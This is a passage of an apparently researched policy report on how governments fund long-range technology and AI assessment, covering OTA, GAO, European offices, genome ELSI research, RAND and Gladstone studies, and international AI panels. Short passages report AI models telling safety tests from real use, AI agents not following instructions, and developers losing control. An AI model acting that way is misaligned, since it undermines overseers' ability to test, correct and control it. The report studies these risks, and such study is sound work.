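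Houghton offered a compromise that would have cut the Office of Technology Assessment's (OTA) budget from $22 million to $15 million and moved most of its analysts to the Congressional Research Service. The House adopted a version of it, according to a Senate committee report, but the Senate committee thought the merger would harm the research service, and the compromise did not become law. Kennedy, by then the vice chair of OTA's board, wrote in a letter in OTA's last *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996) that its supporters had come up "a few votes short".

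The staff spent the final months finishing what they could. They had to abandon some large studies, including one on how to protect the country from weapons of mass destruction held by terrorists or small states.

Few members came to OTA's defence, and duplication and bias do not fully explain why. The Federation of American Scientists argues that too few members had ever used the office. Only committee leaders and the board could ask for a study, which protected the staff from hundreds of competing requests but gave ordinary members little contact with OTA. Many of the new Republican chairs barely knew it. John Gibbons, who had run OTA for 14 years, said, "If you belong to everyone, you belong to no one." The saving was tiny by federal standards, but closing OTA let Republicans show that they were cutting Congress's own budget too.

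### Attempts to bring it back

Congress never repealed the law that created OTA, so it could reopen the office by funding it. It did this with the Administrative Conference of the United States, which studies how federal agencies make decisions. Congress stopped funding the conference in the same year as OTA and revived it in 2009 with $1.5 million.

OTA's supporters have asked for less money over time, with little success.

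| Year | Proposal | Money sought | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 and 2003 | Bills by Rush Holt, a New Jersey Democrat and physicist | $20 million a year | Died in committee |
| 2007 | Part of an energy bill by Chuck Hagel, a Nebraska Republican | $25 million a year | Died in committee |
| 2011 to 2017 | Four amendments to House spending bills | $2.5 million each | All failed, one of them by 179 votes to 223 |
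| 2019 | Item in the House spending bill for 2020 | $6 million | Passed the House, but missing from the final act |
| 2025 | Request from 34 House Democrats | $6 million | OTA still had no funding in late 2026 |
| 2026 | Bill to create a Congressional Office of Technology | No amount specified | Introduced in October |

The $6 million that the House approved in 2019 was about 18 per cent of OTA's last full budget, adjusted for inflation. That would have paid for a small office, which could have grown if members found it useful.

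Few Republicans have supported bills to modernise OTA. In 2019 Mark Takano, a California Democrat, introduced one with 50 Democratic co-sponsors and one Republican. When he and his colleagues reintroduced it in the next two Congresses, the number of co-sponsors fell to 31 and then to 11, according to Duffany. Thom Tillis, a Republican senator, sponsored matching bills in 2019 and again later, but neither became law.

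Takano tried again on 29 October 2026 with four co-sponsors, including a Republican, Jay Obernolte. They argue in Rep. Don Beyer's *Reps. Takano, Beyer, Casten, Foster, and Obernolte Lead Bipartisan Coalition* (2026) that Congress needs unbiased advice because AI, biotechnology and fusion energy are changing everyday life. The Federation of American Scientists makes the argument more sharply in *I Want My OTA* (2026), warning that AI companies' lobbyists are offering draft bills to members who lack the expertise to judge them. Rep. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, has said that Congress needs to "dramatically increase" its basic knowledge to legislate well on AI.

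*Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress’ tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that the new office would have to answer questions within two weeks and avoid repeating work by GAO and the Congressional Research Service. The office could also borrow scientists and engineers from universities and companies for up to a year. These rules respond to the complaints of 1995.

The two-week rule is a drawback for long-term analysis, however. In two weeks an analyst can explain how an AI agent works or summarise the evidence on job losses so far, but could not model the tax system in 2040. If the same small staff had to handle both kinds of work, members' urgent questions would probably crowd out the longer studies. The quick answers could still help the office survive by making it useful to the many members who never used OTA. The bill will lapse unless Congress passes it before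 the session ends in early January.

### GAO's technology team

Congress began asking GAO for technology assessments in 2001. In 2019, at Congress's direction, GAO created a team called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics. The team grew from 49 staff that year to 129 by July 2022, and GAO expected it to reach 165 in 2023 (GAO 2022, *September 2022 Update*). That made it about as large as OTA had been. However, the team also audits federal science programmes and advises other GAO teams on engineering, so its staff spend only some of their time on technology assessment.

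The team answers quick questions much more readily than OTA did. By March 2025 it had published 32 technology assessments and 53 two-page explainers, and in 2024 it gave Congress more than 90 technical consultations (GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025)). Its chief scientist, Sterling Thomas, said in 2025 that it could meet "almost any" congressional need for advice on science and technology. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the team's output weakens the argument that Congress has had no technical advice since 1995.

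GAO's technology assessments may not address the long-term effects of AI. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026) lists 44 assessments that GAO has published or started since 2019. Eight have AI in their titles. Three of these are about medicine or drug development, and others cover cybersecurity, natural hazards, and how companies build and sell generative AI. Only one title, on generative AI's environmental and human effects, suggests a broad study of AI's effects on society. GAO published that assessment in 2025 and released a two-page explainer on AI agents in September of that year.

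GAO also scans for technologies that could affect Americans within ten years, a reasonable horizon for planning but only half that of the last *Global Trends*. Its first paper on such trends, published in November 2024, covers gene editing, manufacturing in space and biodegradable plastics. The second, from April 2026, covers neural implants, general-purpose robots and ways to deal with debris in orbit. General-purpose robots would depend on AI, but neither paper is mainly about AI.

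GAO could do more if Congress asked. Requests and legal mandates from Congress take up at least 95 per cent of its resources, so its subjects mostly reflect what members want to know. A committee could commission scenarios for employment in 2040. The House bill on AI and the workforce from June 2026 would be a step towards that, although it allows only a year for the work. Some outside critics doubt that an agency of auditors would be good at this. Auditors compare a programme with its rules or targets, but there is nothing yet to compare a scenario with.

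The team has money but no law of its own, the reverse of OTA's position. Congress created it through instructions in committee reports, so a future head of GAO could shrink it without a change in the law.

GAO's funding is not secure either. In 2025 House Republicans proposed cutting its budget by about half. Gene Dodaro, then its head, warned that the agency would lose 63 per cent of its staff and have to curtail its work on science and technology. The cut did not become law, and GAO's appropriation for 2026 stayed at its 2025 level of $812 million. Rising costs are still reducing its staff. Even if Congress grants the 5.9 per cent increase that GAO has requested for 2027, the agency will have a tenth fewer staff than in 2024.

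The *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill from the federal biotechnology commission NSCEB, would write the team into law for ten years, make horizon scanning one of its duties and provide $13.4 million a year. The bill still needed sponsors in July. GAO spends about $221,000 a year on each employee, so the money would pay for roughly 60 people, fewer than half of the team's staff in 2022, and would have to supplement the team's existing budget. The bill would still protect the scanning work better than a committee report does, because the team would have a legal duty to look ahead even in a year when no member of Congress asked it to.

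The commission has also drafted the *Tech CONNECT Act of 2026*, a bill to create an Office of the Congressional Science and Technology Advisor. The National Academy of Public Administration proposed an office of that name in 2019, after Congress ordered a study of its own technical advice. The academy wanted the adviser to help committees hire experts and to lead horizon scanning. It did not evaluate reviving OTA, because it thought Congress had made clear that it wanted GAO to do technology assessment. One member of the academy's panel asked whether a revived OTA could keep the support of a Congress that had declined to fund it for 25 years.

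### Germany and Denmark

OTA's methods spread abroad before it closed. By Houghton's count, Austria, Britain, Denmark, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the European Community had all copied or adapted them by 1995.

The German parliament, the Bundestag, has had a technology office called TAB since 1990. A research institute in Karlsruhe runs it under a multiyear contract, and a parliamentary committee chooses the subjects. The analysts work for the institute, not parliament. TAB comes up for renewal less often than OTA did, but the Bundestag can still let the contract expire or give it to someone else.

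TAB has worked on AI at different speeds. In 2020 it published a long study of autonomous weapons, when most of the systems covered were still in development. In April 2023, less than five months after ChatGPT was released, it gave the Bundestag a paper on how language models work and how they could affect education and other fields. A full OTA assessment would have taken more than a year. But the 2023 paper dealt with a product that millions of people were already using, so it was closer to a briefing than to long-term analysis.

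The Danish Board of Technology became known for involving the public. At its consensus conferences, a panel of ordinary citizens questioned experts and wrote its own conclusions. Some American critics thought OTA had involved the public too little, and a report for the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, urged any successor to adopt the European approach, according to the Congressional Research Service.

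The Danish government withdrew the Board's state funding in the 2012 budget, despite the Board's international reputation. The Board continued as an independent foundation that competes for project grants, many of them from the European Union. It has since organised public consultations for the Human Brain Project, a European research programme that combined neuroscience with computing, including work on AI. The foundation can still study how AI may affect Danish society, but it must now find funding for each study.

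## What have governments paid universities and contractors to study?

Many university researchers have always found money for one project at a time, as the Danish foundation does now. Governments have mostly paid them through research grants, largely for work on problems that already exist. Two American contracts funded more ambitious work, and both produced reports on catastrophic risk in 2024.

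### The genome precedent

The Human Genome Project, which mapped human DNA between 1990 and 2003, was the first federally funded science programme in the United States to spend part of its budget studying its own effects. James Watson, co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, ran the project at the National Institutes of Health (NIH). He promised the money in October 1988 in reply to a reporter's question at a press conference. *Self-Critical Federal Science* describes the decision as unilateral. There was good reason to worry about the science, because American states had sterilised people in the name of eugenics and people could now lose a job or health insurance over a genetic test.

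The NIH began by spending 3 per cent of its genome budget on the ethical, legal and social implications (ELSI) of the research, and raised this to 5 per cent in 1991. The Department of Energy, its federal partner, had no such fund until Senator Al Gore challenged one of its officials at a hearing in 1989. In 1993 Congress made 5 per cent the legal minimum at the NIH. The minimum still applies to research grants from the National Human Genome Research Institute (NHGRI), and in fiscal 2023 it came to $23.53 million, according to NHGRI's *Connecting with the Ethical, Legal & Social Implications (ELSI) Research Program* (2024).

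The early grants funded research on questions such as who should see a person's test results, whether insurers could use them, and when doctors should offer a test for a disease they can't treat. By the end of fiscal 1999 the two agencies had spent more than $76 million. NHGRI later added research centres and training, which took 18 per cent of the ELSI budget in 2020. When the programme started, almost nothing had been written on the social effects of a new technology apart from narrow technology assessments. ELSI researchers have since produced thousands of articles and books.

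Dolan, Lee and Cho (2022), in *Three decades of ethical, legal, and social implications research*, also credit the field with some influence on the law. Their examples include the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act of 2008, which stops employers and health insurers from using genetic information against people, and the Supreme Court's ruling against gene patents held by Myriad Genetics. Dolan works at a centre that NHGRI funds, so she has a stake in the programme's reputation. The 2008 act came 18 years after the programme began, and many other people campaigned for it.

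Critics complained from the start that the research rarely reached policymakers. In 1992 a House committee found that the ELSI programme was designed mainly to support academic research, and recommended a separate advisory commission. Benowitz reported in *Scientists Struggling With Concerns Raised By Genome Project Progress* that Paul Billings of Stanford thought ELSI had failed to create a "regulatory arena" for genetics.

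A working group of outside experts, with task forces on insurance and privacy, was the part of the programme closest to policy. Its chair, Lori Andrews, resigned in February 1996 and accused the genome centre of interfering with the group's budget and public positions. She later reported that Watson had said he wanted a group that would "talk and talk and never get anything done". The other members left after an official review proposed replacing the group, and by 1997 it no longer existed.

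In 2005 NHGRI's advisers concluded that the programme lacked the legal power to present policy recommendations to Congress effectively. Dolan and colleagues think funders should not require every grant to show a direct effect on policy. They want funders to decide who is responsible for turning research into policy options, and to train and support researchers if they are given that job.

The fixed share protected the amount of funding, but the genome institute still set the priorities. It needed volunteers for its studies and patients willing to take genetic tests, so it had little reason to fund research that might discourage them. A review in 2000 found that very few of the grants funded legal, philosophical or economic studies.

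### AI in the US research plans

The White House borrowed the ELSI idea for AI. Its 2016 research plan made ELSI work one of seven goals, and the 2019 and 2023 updates kept it. Officials asked for public comments before the 2023 update and received more than 60, most of which raised either this goal or the safety and security of AI, according to the Executive Office of the President's *National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan 2023 Update* (2023).

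Unlike the genome project, none of the three plans reserved a share of the research budget for the goal. Most of the examples of such work in the 2023 summary are technical: AI that can explain its decisions, designs that protect privacy, and ways to measure fairness and accountability. A project to make hiring software fairer would fit this description more easily than a study of how AI might change the labour market by 2045.

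The plans specified no sum, so it is hard to tell how much money followed. The programmes aimed directly at the subject were small. In 2019 the National Science Foundation (NSF), the main federal funder of university research outside medicine, and Amazon each committed up to $10 million over three years to research on fairness in AI. In 2024 NSF and several private foundations started a $16 million programme on the responsible design of technology. By then NSF was spending more than $700 million a year on AI. Five per cent of that would have been $35 million a year, although some of NSF's ordinary grants also dealt with AI's social effects.

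The Trump administration asked for comments on a new research plan in April 2025. Three months later, its AI Action Plan described the research plan as forthcoming and said it should prioritize the technical problems of making AI systems easier to understand, easier to control and more robust. Employment got separate attention through the Labor Department's research hub, but it is unclear how much the research plan will cover other effects on society.

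### Cancelled grants at the National Science Foundation

In April 2025 NSF began cancelling grants that it said no longer matched its priorities. It singled out work on diversity and misinformation, and AI is clearly relevant to the latter. By that summer it had cancelled more than 1,500 grants, with heavy losses in education research and the social sciences. Federal judges later ordered it to restore some of them, including many at the University of California.

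A grant may lose much of its value before a court restores it. A team that follows the same workers for ten years can't go back and interview them about the months it missed, and its junior staff may have found other jobs. Long studies, which are the most likely to show how a technology changes society, are also the most exposed to interruptions.

For 2026 the White House asked Congress to cut NSF's budget by more than half, to $3.9 billion. Congress refused and provided about $8.75 billion, slightly less than the year before. That did not guarantee funding for social science. NSF had cancelled the 2025 grants without a vote in Congress, and its officials can still move money between fields within the limits that Congress sets.

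### A European grant for long-range thinking

The European Research Council (ERC), which funds individual researchers with European Union money, paid for some of the earliest academic work on AI's long-term risks. In 2015 it awarded about €2 million to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and had published *Superintelligence* the year before. The grant was for research on how to make ethical decisions when a catastrophe is possible but its probability is very uncertain.

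The best-known result is Bostrom's 2019 paper *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He compared invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been good for humanity or mixed, but one might be a "black ball", a technology that destroys civilisation by default once somebody discovers it. He argued that if such technologies exist, the world may need much stronger global governance and much more intensive policing to survive them, though he acknowledged that mass surveillance carried serious dangers. His argument applies to any technology, including AI, and he did not forecast when a black ball might appear.

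Bostrom also published *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017) during the grant period. He argued that sharing research openly would probably speed up progress and spread its benefits, but could also make the race between developers closer, leaving the leader less time to stop and work on safety. Governments now face this trade-off when deciding how to treat open-weight models, though it would be hard to show that either paper changed a government's decision.

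The ERC judges applications on scientific merit and lets researchers choose the subject, which is probably why it could fund this work. But the grant was temporary, and private donors, mainly Open Philanthropy, gave the institute much more. In 2020, Oxford's philosophy faculty stopped the institute from raising funds or hiring, and the university closed it in April 2024. The institute had donors, and its main problem was that it depended on a university department that no longer wanted it.

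### British grants

The AI Security Institute (AISI) runs a grant programme for what it calls systemic safety, which means protecting the services and institutions that use AI as well as the AI models. The first round drew more than 300 applications. Over 150 outside reviewers cut these to 82, which an expert panel assessed before AISI chose 20, according to its *Strengthening AI Resilience*. Each project received up to £200,000, so the round cost at most £4 million, about 6 per cent of AISI's planned budget for 2025/26.

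About half the projects deal with workplaces, public services, courts, privacy or public information. Gina Neff at Queen Mary University of London is studying how workplaces can counter risks from AI. A team from the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national centre for AI research, is examining how AI-generated disinformation could cause disorder during a security incident. The other projects are more technical, such as one on AI agents that control a computer's operating system.

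AISI expected the projects to produce insights within 12 months, and none of the titles mentions a period further ahead. A year is long enough to find out how a council uses AI now, but too short to observe whether its staff gradually lose the skills they would need to work without it. AISI calls the awards seed grants, so longer studies could follow if it funds them.

UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public funder of research, plans to invest a much larger sum in AI, £1,584 million over the four years to March 2030. Of this, £1,133 million is for government and societal priorities and £452 million to support innovative companies. The annual amount for priorities nearly triples, from £143 million to £397 million.

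UKRI's budget has no line for research on AI's effects on society and doesn't guarantee it any amount, but UKRI may still fund it. The research councils will distribute most of the priorities money, and one of them, the Economic and Social Research Council, funds this kind of work. The council also has £281 million over the same period for projects that researchers propose themselves, on any subject in the social sciences. UKRI has paid for research on AI's effects on society before, including £31 million for Responsible AI UK, a network of universities led from Southampton.

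If UKRI applied the genome rule, the reserved amount would be:

5 per cent × £1,584 million = £79 million, or about £20 million a year

This annual sum would be five times the maximum cost of AISI's first round and more than twice the extra £7.7 million a year that the Treasury gave AIEI. UKRI says its budgets are a guide and that it will adjust them as opportunities arise, so it could add such a share before the next spending review. The American experience suggests that UKRI should also decide who will turn the findings into options for ministers.

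### RAND's assessment of catastrophic risk

In December 2022 Congress passed the Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act as part of the annual defence bill. The act required the homeland security secretary and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) to coordinate an assessment of risks that could set back civilisation worldwide or cause human extinction. They gave the work to a research centre that RAND runs for the Department of Homeland Security. The resulting report, *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment* (Willis, Narayanan and colleagues 2024), came out in late October 2024.

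The study's cost is unclear. The study was one task under a five-year contract worth up to $495 million, according to HigherGov, a database of federal contracts. The Congressional Budget Office also did not estimate what agencies would need to spend to carry out the original Senate bill, which would have created a committee with members from several agencies and required the president to write a strategy.

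The researchers covered AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics and supervolcanoes. They searched databases for unclassified studies and summarised what they found. Two of them wrote the part on AI. The law called for estimates of likelihood where feasible and credible, and for a judgement on whether each risk would change over the next ten years. The evidence was far better for some hazards than for others.

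| Hazard | Likelihood | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Very large asteroid or comet | About once in 10 million years | Geological record and astronomical observations |
| Supervolcano | About once in 15,000 years | Clear evidence of past eruptions, less certainty about global effects |
| Nuclear war | Estimates for this century run from negligible to over 80 per cent | Direct effects well understood, indirect effects less so |
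| AI catastrophe | Deeply uncertain | Little data and little rigorous modelling |

RAND concluded that AI could make existing dangers worse, including nuclear war and pandemics. AI could also destabilise governments, economies and infrastructure, or leave people with little control over their own future. The researchers counted sudden disasters as well as slow damage, such as harm that builds up as AI becomes part of critical infrastructure. They couldn't determine with any confidence how much the risk from AI would change over the decade.

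This result gave FEMA little it could act on, because the agency's main job is to help the country respond to disasters and recover from them. On response and recovery from an AI catastrophe, the researchers wrote "not applicable", because nobody knew how one would unfold. They had more to suggest on prevention, including human oversight of high-risk decisions, the ability to withdraw a faulty system, and a pause in AI development until safety rules exist, but FEMA has no control over most of these measures.

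One of RAND's recommendations, that governments develop plans for a risk once they have adequate evidence about it, is a poor fit for AI. It works for asteroids, whose behaviour doesn't depend on what people decide. But Collingridge argued that evidence about a new technology may arrive only when changing it has become expensive. RAND partly dealt with this by also recommending federal research to reduce the uncertainty, along with planning methods for uncertainty that research can't remove.

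The AI findings drew little public criticism. Pielke (2024), in *Global Existential Risks*, called the report "well done" but focused on another chapter's finding that climate change is not an existential risk. One fair criticism of the AI chapter is that, as a review of published studies, it was bound to age quickly in a field that changes every few months.

The report also came out days before a presidential election, and the administration that had commissioned it left office within three months. It is unclear whether FEMA changed any plan because of it. RAND had cited *Global Trends 2040* as the first report in its series to discuss existential risk, and less than a year later Gabbard closed the group that wrote it.

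### The Gladstone report

The State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which deals with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, at first wanted to know only whether to add AI to the risks it monitors. It invited bids for a report in October 2022 and awarded the contract in November, the month OpenAI released ChatGPT. The contract cost $250,000, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*.

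Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefed officials on AI, won the contract. Its founders had been warning the government about AI since 2021, and the bureau asked for bids after hearing one of their briefings, so the company helped create demand for the study it sold. That isn't unusual in government contracting, and few other firms knew the subject in 2022, but the bureau was unlikely to get a sceptical answer.

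Three authors worked on the report for 13 months and spoke to more than 200 people. Egan reported in *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene* that these included executives of leading AI companies, weapons experts and national security officials. Some safety staff told the authors that their employers' incentives worried them. Interviews like these are a good way to learn what insiders fear, but a much weaker guide to how likely the feared events are.

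*Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), the report's executive summary, identified two main dangers. Someone could use advanced AI as a weapon, for instance to design a biological or cyber attack, or its developers could lose control of it. It said competition made both dangers worse, because a company that slowed down to improve safety or security could fall behind.

Their proposals went far beyond the bureau's question. They wanted temporary safeguards and an office to monitor AI within one to three years, followed by criminal and civil liability, an international agency, and a regulator with licensing powers. They proposed that Congress make it illegal to train models with more than a set amount of computing power. They also wanted officials to urgently consider banning the publication of powerful models' weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves), with prison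 as a possible penalty.

To set the limits, Gladstone proposed measuring how long it would take someone to train a model from scratch that matched the best available. It called this the breakout time, a term from nuclear policy. In its example, regulators would try to keep the breakout time for a model like GPT-4, then OpenAI's best, at 18 months or more under worst-case assumptions. The example was soon outdated, because in July 2024, five months after Gladstone delivered the report, Meta released a model of roughly GPT-4's ability. Anyone could download it, so nobody needed to train their own.

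Reaction to the report was mixed. Greg Allen, an AI policy expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to adopt the limit on training. He also doubted that an American ban on open models would work if developers could move to Europe. David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, saw "a lot of hype" but also real threats, as quoted in TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024). The report itself acknowledges that some of its recommendations might be flawed and asks for experts to check them.

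The authors also had commercial and political interests. They urged the government to spend heavily on educating officials about AI, which was Gladstone's own business. One of them, Mark Beall, had already left the company when the report was published, and that day he launched a political fundraising group to campaign for AI safety laws. These interests don't make the warnings wrong, but a reader would have trouble separating the analysis from the campaigning. OTA avoided that problem by setting out options without choosing between them.

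The bureau at least had a decision to make, but whether the report affected it is unknown because the State Department did not answer TIME's questions about it. The report's first page carried a notice that its views were not the government's. In June 2024, Gladstone AI (2024) turned the plan into a guide for Congress and pointed out where it matched bills that members had already proposed.

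## What do governments fund jointly?

RAND and Gladstone each wrote for one government, which did not have to act on the result. Governments have also supported three analyses of AI for many countries to use: the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific panel at the United Nations, and work on AI futures at the OECD. Governments share the costs of this work less widely than the results. Britain commissioned the safety report. All UN members pay into the UN's general budget, but the panel's only named donors are three governments and a private fund.

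### Why share the work?

The main reason for joint funding is a shortage of people. Most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable AI models, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Rwanda would struggle to hire a team like AISI's, but it has nominated an adviser to the International AI Safety Report and can use the findings. A scientist from Australia's national research agency also sat on the advisory panel, and the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026* (2025), a web page, summarises the report for Australian readers.

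Joint funding may also protect the work from political interference. Tulsi Gabbard could scrap *Global Trends* because a single administration employed everyone who wrote it. A government that dislikes an international report can withdraw its support but can't stop the others from publishing it.

The drawback is that a shared report is a public good, so each government has a reason to let the others pay for it.

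### The International AI Safety Report

World leaders at the Bletchley summit in 2023 asked for a shared scientific account of advanced AI. The British government commissioned that account, the International AI Safety Report, according to *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, by the report's Office of the Chair. AISI supplies nine of the 14 named secretariat staff, and Mila, a Canadian research institute, supplies the other five. The British Crown owns the copyright. It is unclear what the report costs or whether other governments contribute.

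Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who founded Mila, leads a writing team of more than 30 people. Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN each nominated an adviser. The advisers comment on drafts, as do reviewers from civil society and from companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The writers decide which comments to accept, and no government has formal power to change the text.

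In the second edition, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) found that AI was improving quickly but unevenly. Leading systems reached gold-medal standard on Mathematical Olympiad questions but still struggled to count the objects in a picture. Safety tests had become less reliable because models could more often tell a test from real use. They found no effect on overall employment so far, but some signs of falling demand for junior workers in occupations exposed to AI, such as writing.

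The International AI Safety Report described an "evidence dilemma". Governments may lock in measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people unprotected if they wait for proof. This is close to Collingridge's dilemma of control.

The report looks ahead only to 2030, so it isn't long-term analysis in the usual sense. It says AI progress could slow down, continue at its recent pace, or accelerate dramatically if AI began to speed up AI research.

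The 2026 International AI Safety Report is narrower than the first edition, published in January 2025, which also covered bias, privacy, copyright and the environment. Bengio and colleagues now concentrate on risks from the most capable systems, where they think the scientific evidence is weakest. They leave broader effects to others, including the UN panel, though they kept chapters on jobs and human autonomy. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), the report's main host, had moved away from bias a year earlier. Nothing indicates that British ministers asked for the narrower scope, but the similar change in focus would raise fewer doubts if several governments ran the secretariat.

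### The UN panel

The UN panel has a firmer legal basis. The UN General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (26 August 2025) created it with 40 experts who serve for three years. No more than two may share a nationality or an employer. The resolution covers only non-military AI, so the panel can't study the questions that Congress gave to the Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee.

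More than 2,600 people applied to join the panel. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, proposed 40 of them, and the General Assembly appointed them in February 2026. They elected Bengio and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize, as co-chairs. The panel's findings are "not subject to UN review or approval", according to the United Nations' *FAQ*. Governments can give the co-chairs their views in the General Assembly up to twice a year, but the resolution doesn't let them approve the text.

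It didn't give the panel a budget either. It told Guterres to support the panel from existing resources and encouraged voluntary contributions. At a press conference, a South African journalist asked him how the UN could do that when it expected to run out of money in July. Guterres said he was sure there would be ways to find the funding, according to a United Nations transcript.

Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, which draws on a technology fortune, funded the panel. The panel's secretariat acknowledged that the panel could not have done its work without them. Only three of the UN's 193 member states contributed, which is roughly what one would expect, since every country can read the report for free.

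The panel first met in March and published its preliminary report on 1 July. Its central warning was that safeguards can't keep up with AI's growing abilities. It estimated that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China 15 per cent. It found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow their instructions, and growing evidence that some already don't. It thought AI could create new kinds of work, but could shift wealth from workers to owners of capital without investment in skills and labour-market institutions.

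The resolution sets no time horizon, and the panel's job of summarising existing research favours a focus on the present. In July the panel expected that AI agents would soon complete software tasks that take a programmer days or weeks, if recent trends continued. By November, METR had found that the best public models could already complete some tasks at the lower end of that range.

A week after the report came out, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues criticised the panel for naming its donors without giving amounts or conditions (*The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*, 2026). They also wanted it to publish its members' declarations of interests. The resolution requires candidates to declare their interests, but not publicly. They had no evidence that anyone had influenced the findings. Dignum had served on the UN advisory body that proposed the panel, so she was not hostile to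 the idea.

The amounts matter because if Germany supplied most of the money, the panel's future could depend on one budget negotiation in Berlin. Tucker and colleagues recommend a common fund, so that nobody can connect a donor's payment to a particular piece of work.

Another good criticism is that the panel published a broad consensus and noted only that members might not endorse every point, although its mandate is to record scientific disagreement as well as consensus. A minister deciding how much to spend on retraining needs to know where the experts disagree and why. The panel had three months to write the report and may not have had time to explain this.

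### The OECD's scenarios

The OECD could start work on AI's future without a summit or a UN resolution, because it already had analysts and a budget. Its member countries pay annual dues and can add voluntary contributions for particular projects. It is unclear how the OECD divided the cost of its AI futures work between dues and voluntary contributions.

By 2024, the OECD's Expert Group on AI Futures had surveyed its members and held exercises in which they described good and bad futures, then looked for actions that would lead towards the good ones, according to meeting minutes (OECD, 2024). In February 2026, the OECD published *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), which presents four scenarios for 2030, ranging from stalled progress to acceleration, and treats them all as plausible.

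The six authors published it as a working paper, with a notice that it does not represent the official views of the OECD or its members. As with GO-Science's scenarios, which carry a similar label, the notice probably lets the authors write more freely but means that no government has to respond.

The scenarios reached a wider audience through the *International AI Safety Report*, which used them in its chapter on capabilities by 2030. The two publications therefore don't provide separate evidence about the future. The safety report also overlaps with the UN panel. Bengio leads the report and co-chairs the panel, and two other panel members, Teresa Ludermir and Bernhard Schölkopf, were senior advisers on the report. The report and the panel both warn of an "evidence dilemma", but these aren't two independent opinions.

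### Comparison with the climate panel

The UN panel's supporters and critics often compare it with the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, as the United Nations University's *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025) points out. The two differ most in how fast they work and how much control governments have over the text.

| Body | Who pays | Governments' power over the text | How far ahead | How often |
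|---|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report* | Commissioned by Britain; other funders unclear | Nominees comment on drafts | 2030 | About once a year |
| UN panel on AI | UN resources and voluntary donors | None | No set horizon | Once a year |
| OECD scenarios | The OECD, from dues or voluntary contributions | Published as the authors' own views | 2030 | No fixed schedule |
| Climate panel | Voluntary contributions from governments | Line-by-line approval of the summary | 2100 and beyond | Every six to seven years |

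The climate panel's long cycle leaves time for extensive review of its drafts, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. AI changes too fast for such a long cycle. If a panel had started a seven-year assessment when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, it would publish in late 2029. Even annual reports may be too slow. Bengio's team issued two interim updates between its first two editions. The UN panel can publish short thematic briefs to keep up with changes, although these get less scientific scrutiny than the main report.

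Government delegates approve the climate panel's Summary for Policymakers line by line. A country that wants weaker wording can hold out for it, but once its delegates have agreed to a sentence, its government can't easily dismiss that sentence as the opinion of some scientists. Neither AI report has that advantage. A minister who dislikes the UN panel's findings, for example, can truthfully say that no government agreed to them.

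For early warning, the AI bodies have probably made the better choice by not requiring governments to approve each sentence. Negotiating the text would take time, and the sentences most likely to be cut would be those about uncertain but serious dangers. Formal approval would be more useful if governments were negotiating a treaty and needed an agreed set of facts. Even then, approval wouldn't bind later governments. American delegates had approved the climate panel's summaries for decades before the United States left the Paris climate agreement in January 2026.

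### Does sharing protect the work?

The first safety report named the US Commerce Department. American officials commented on drafts of the second, but the government declined to endorse it. It is unclear whether the government objected to the report's contents or to international agreements in general.

The United States also opposed the appointment of the UN panel's members, six months after the General Assembly had created the panel by consensus. An American representative, Lovelace, said her government would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence, and complained about the "nontransparent way" the UN had chosen the members, the Inquirer reported. Guterres replied that the candidates had been independently reviewed, but the three organisations that reviewed them all belong to the UN system. The complaint about authority was weaker, because the panel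 can't make rules or recommend policy.

Both reports came out anyway, and two Americans serve on the UN panel in a personal capacity. But when the same administration turned against *Global Trends*, the report and the office that wrote it both disappeared. To that extent, sharing the work among governments did protect it.

It was a fairly easy test, however, because the United States was not the host or a named donor of either report. The United States can still hurt the UN panel indirectly. It is assessed 22 per cent of the UN's regular budget, so paying late leaves the secretariat with less money. Both bodies also need American cooperation to get evidence, since most of the leading AI companies are American and neither body can compel them to disclose anything. China is developing its own World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening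 US-China divide*. If the two powers each come to trust only their own experts, a shared account will be less useful to everyone else.

The safety report would face a harder test if Britain lost interest in it. A minister could tell AISI to stop running the secretariat, much as Hegseth dissolved ONA by memo. Mila might continue with another sponsor, and the report's open licence would let anyone build on the old text. But it is unclear whether any other government would take over.

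The UN panel depends on a few donors and on the General Assembly, which may decide whether to continue the panel's mandate during a review in the session that opens in September 2027, well before the members' terms end in February 2029. The panel should have published its next annual report before that session, as it is due in May 2027 according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. The OECD's work looks the safest of the three, because the organisation has many paying members and would exist without any interest in AI, though its managers could still move the analysts to another subject.

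### The call for a global framework

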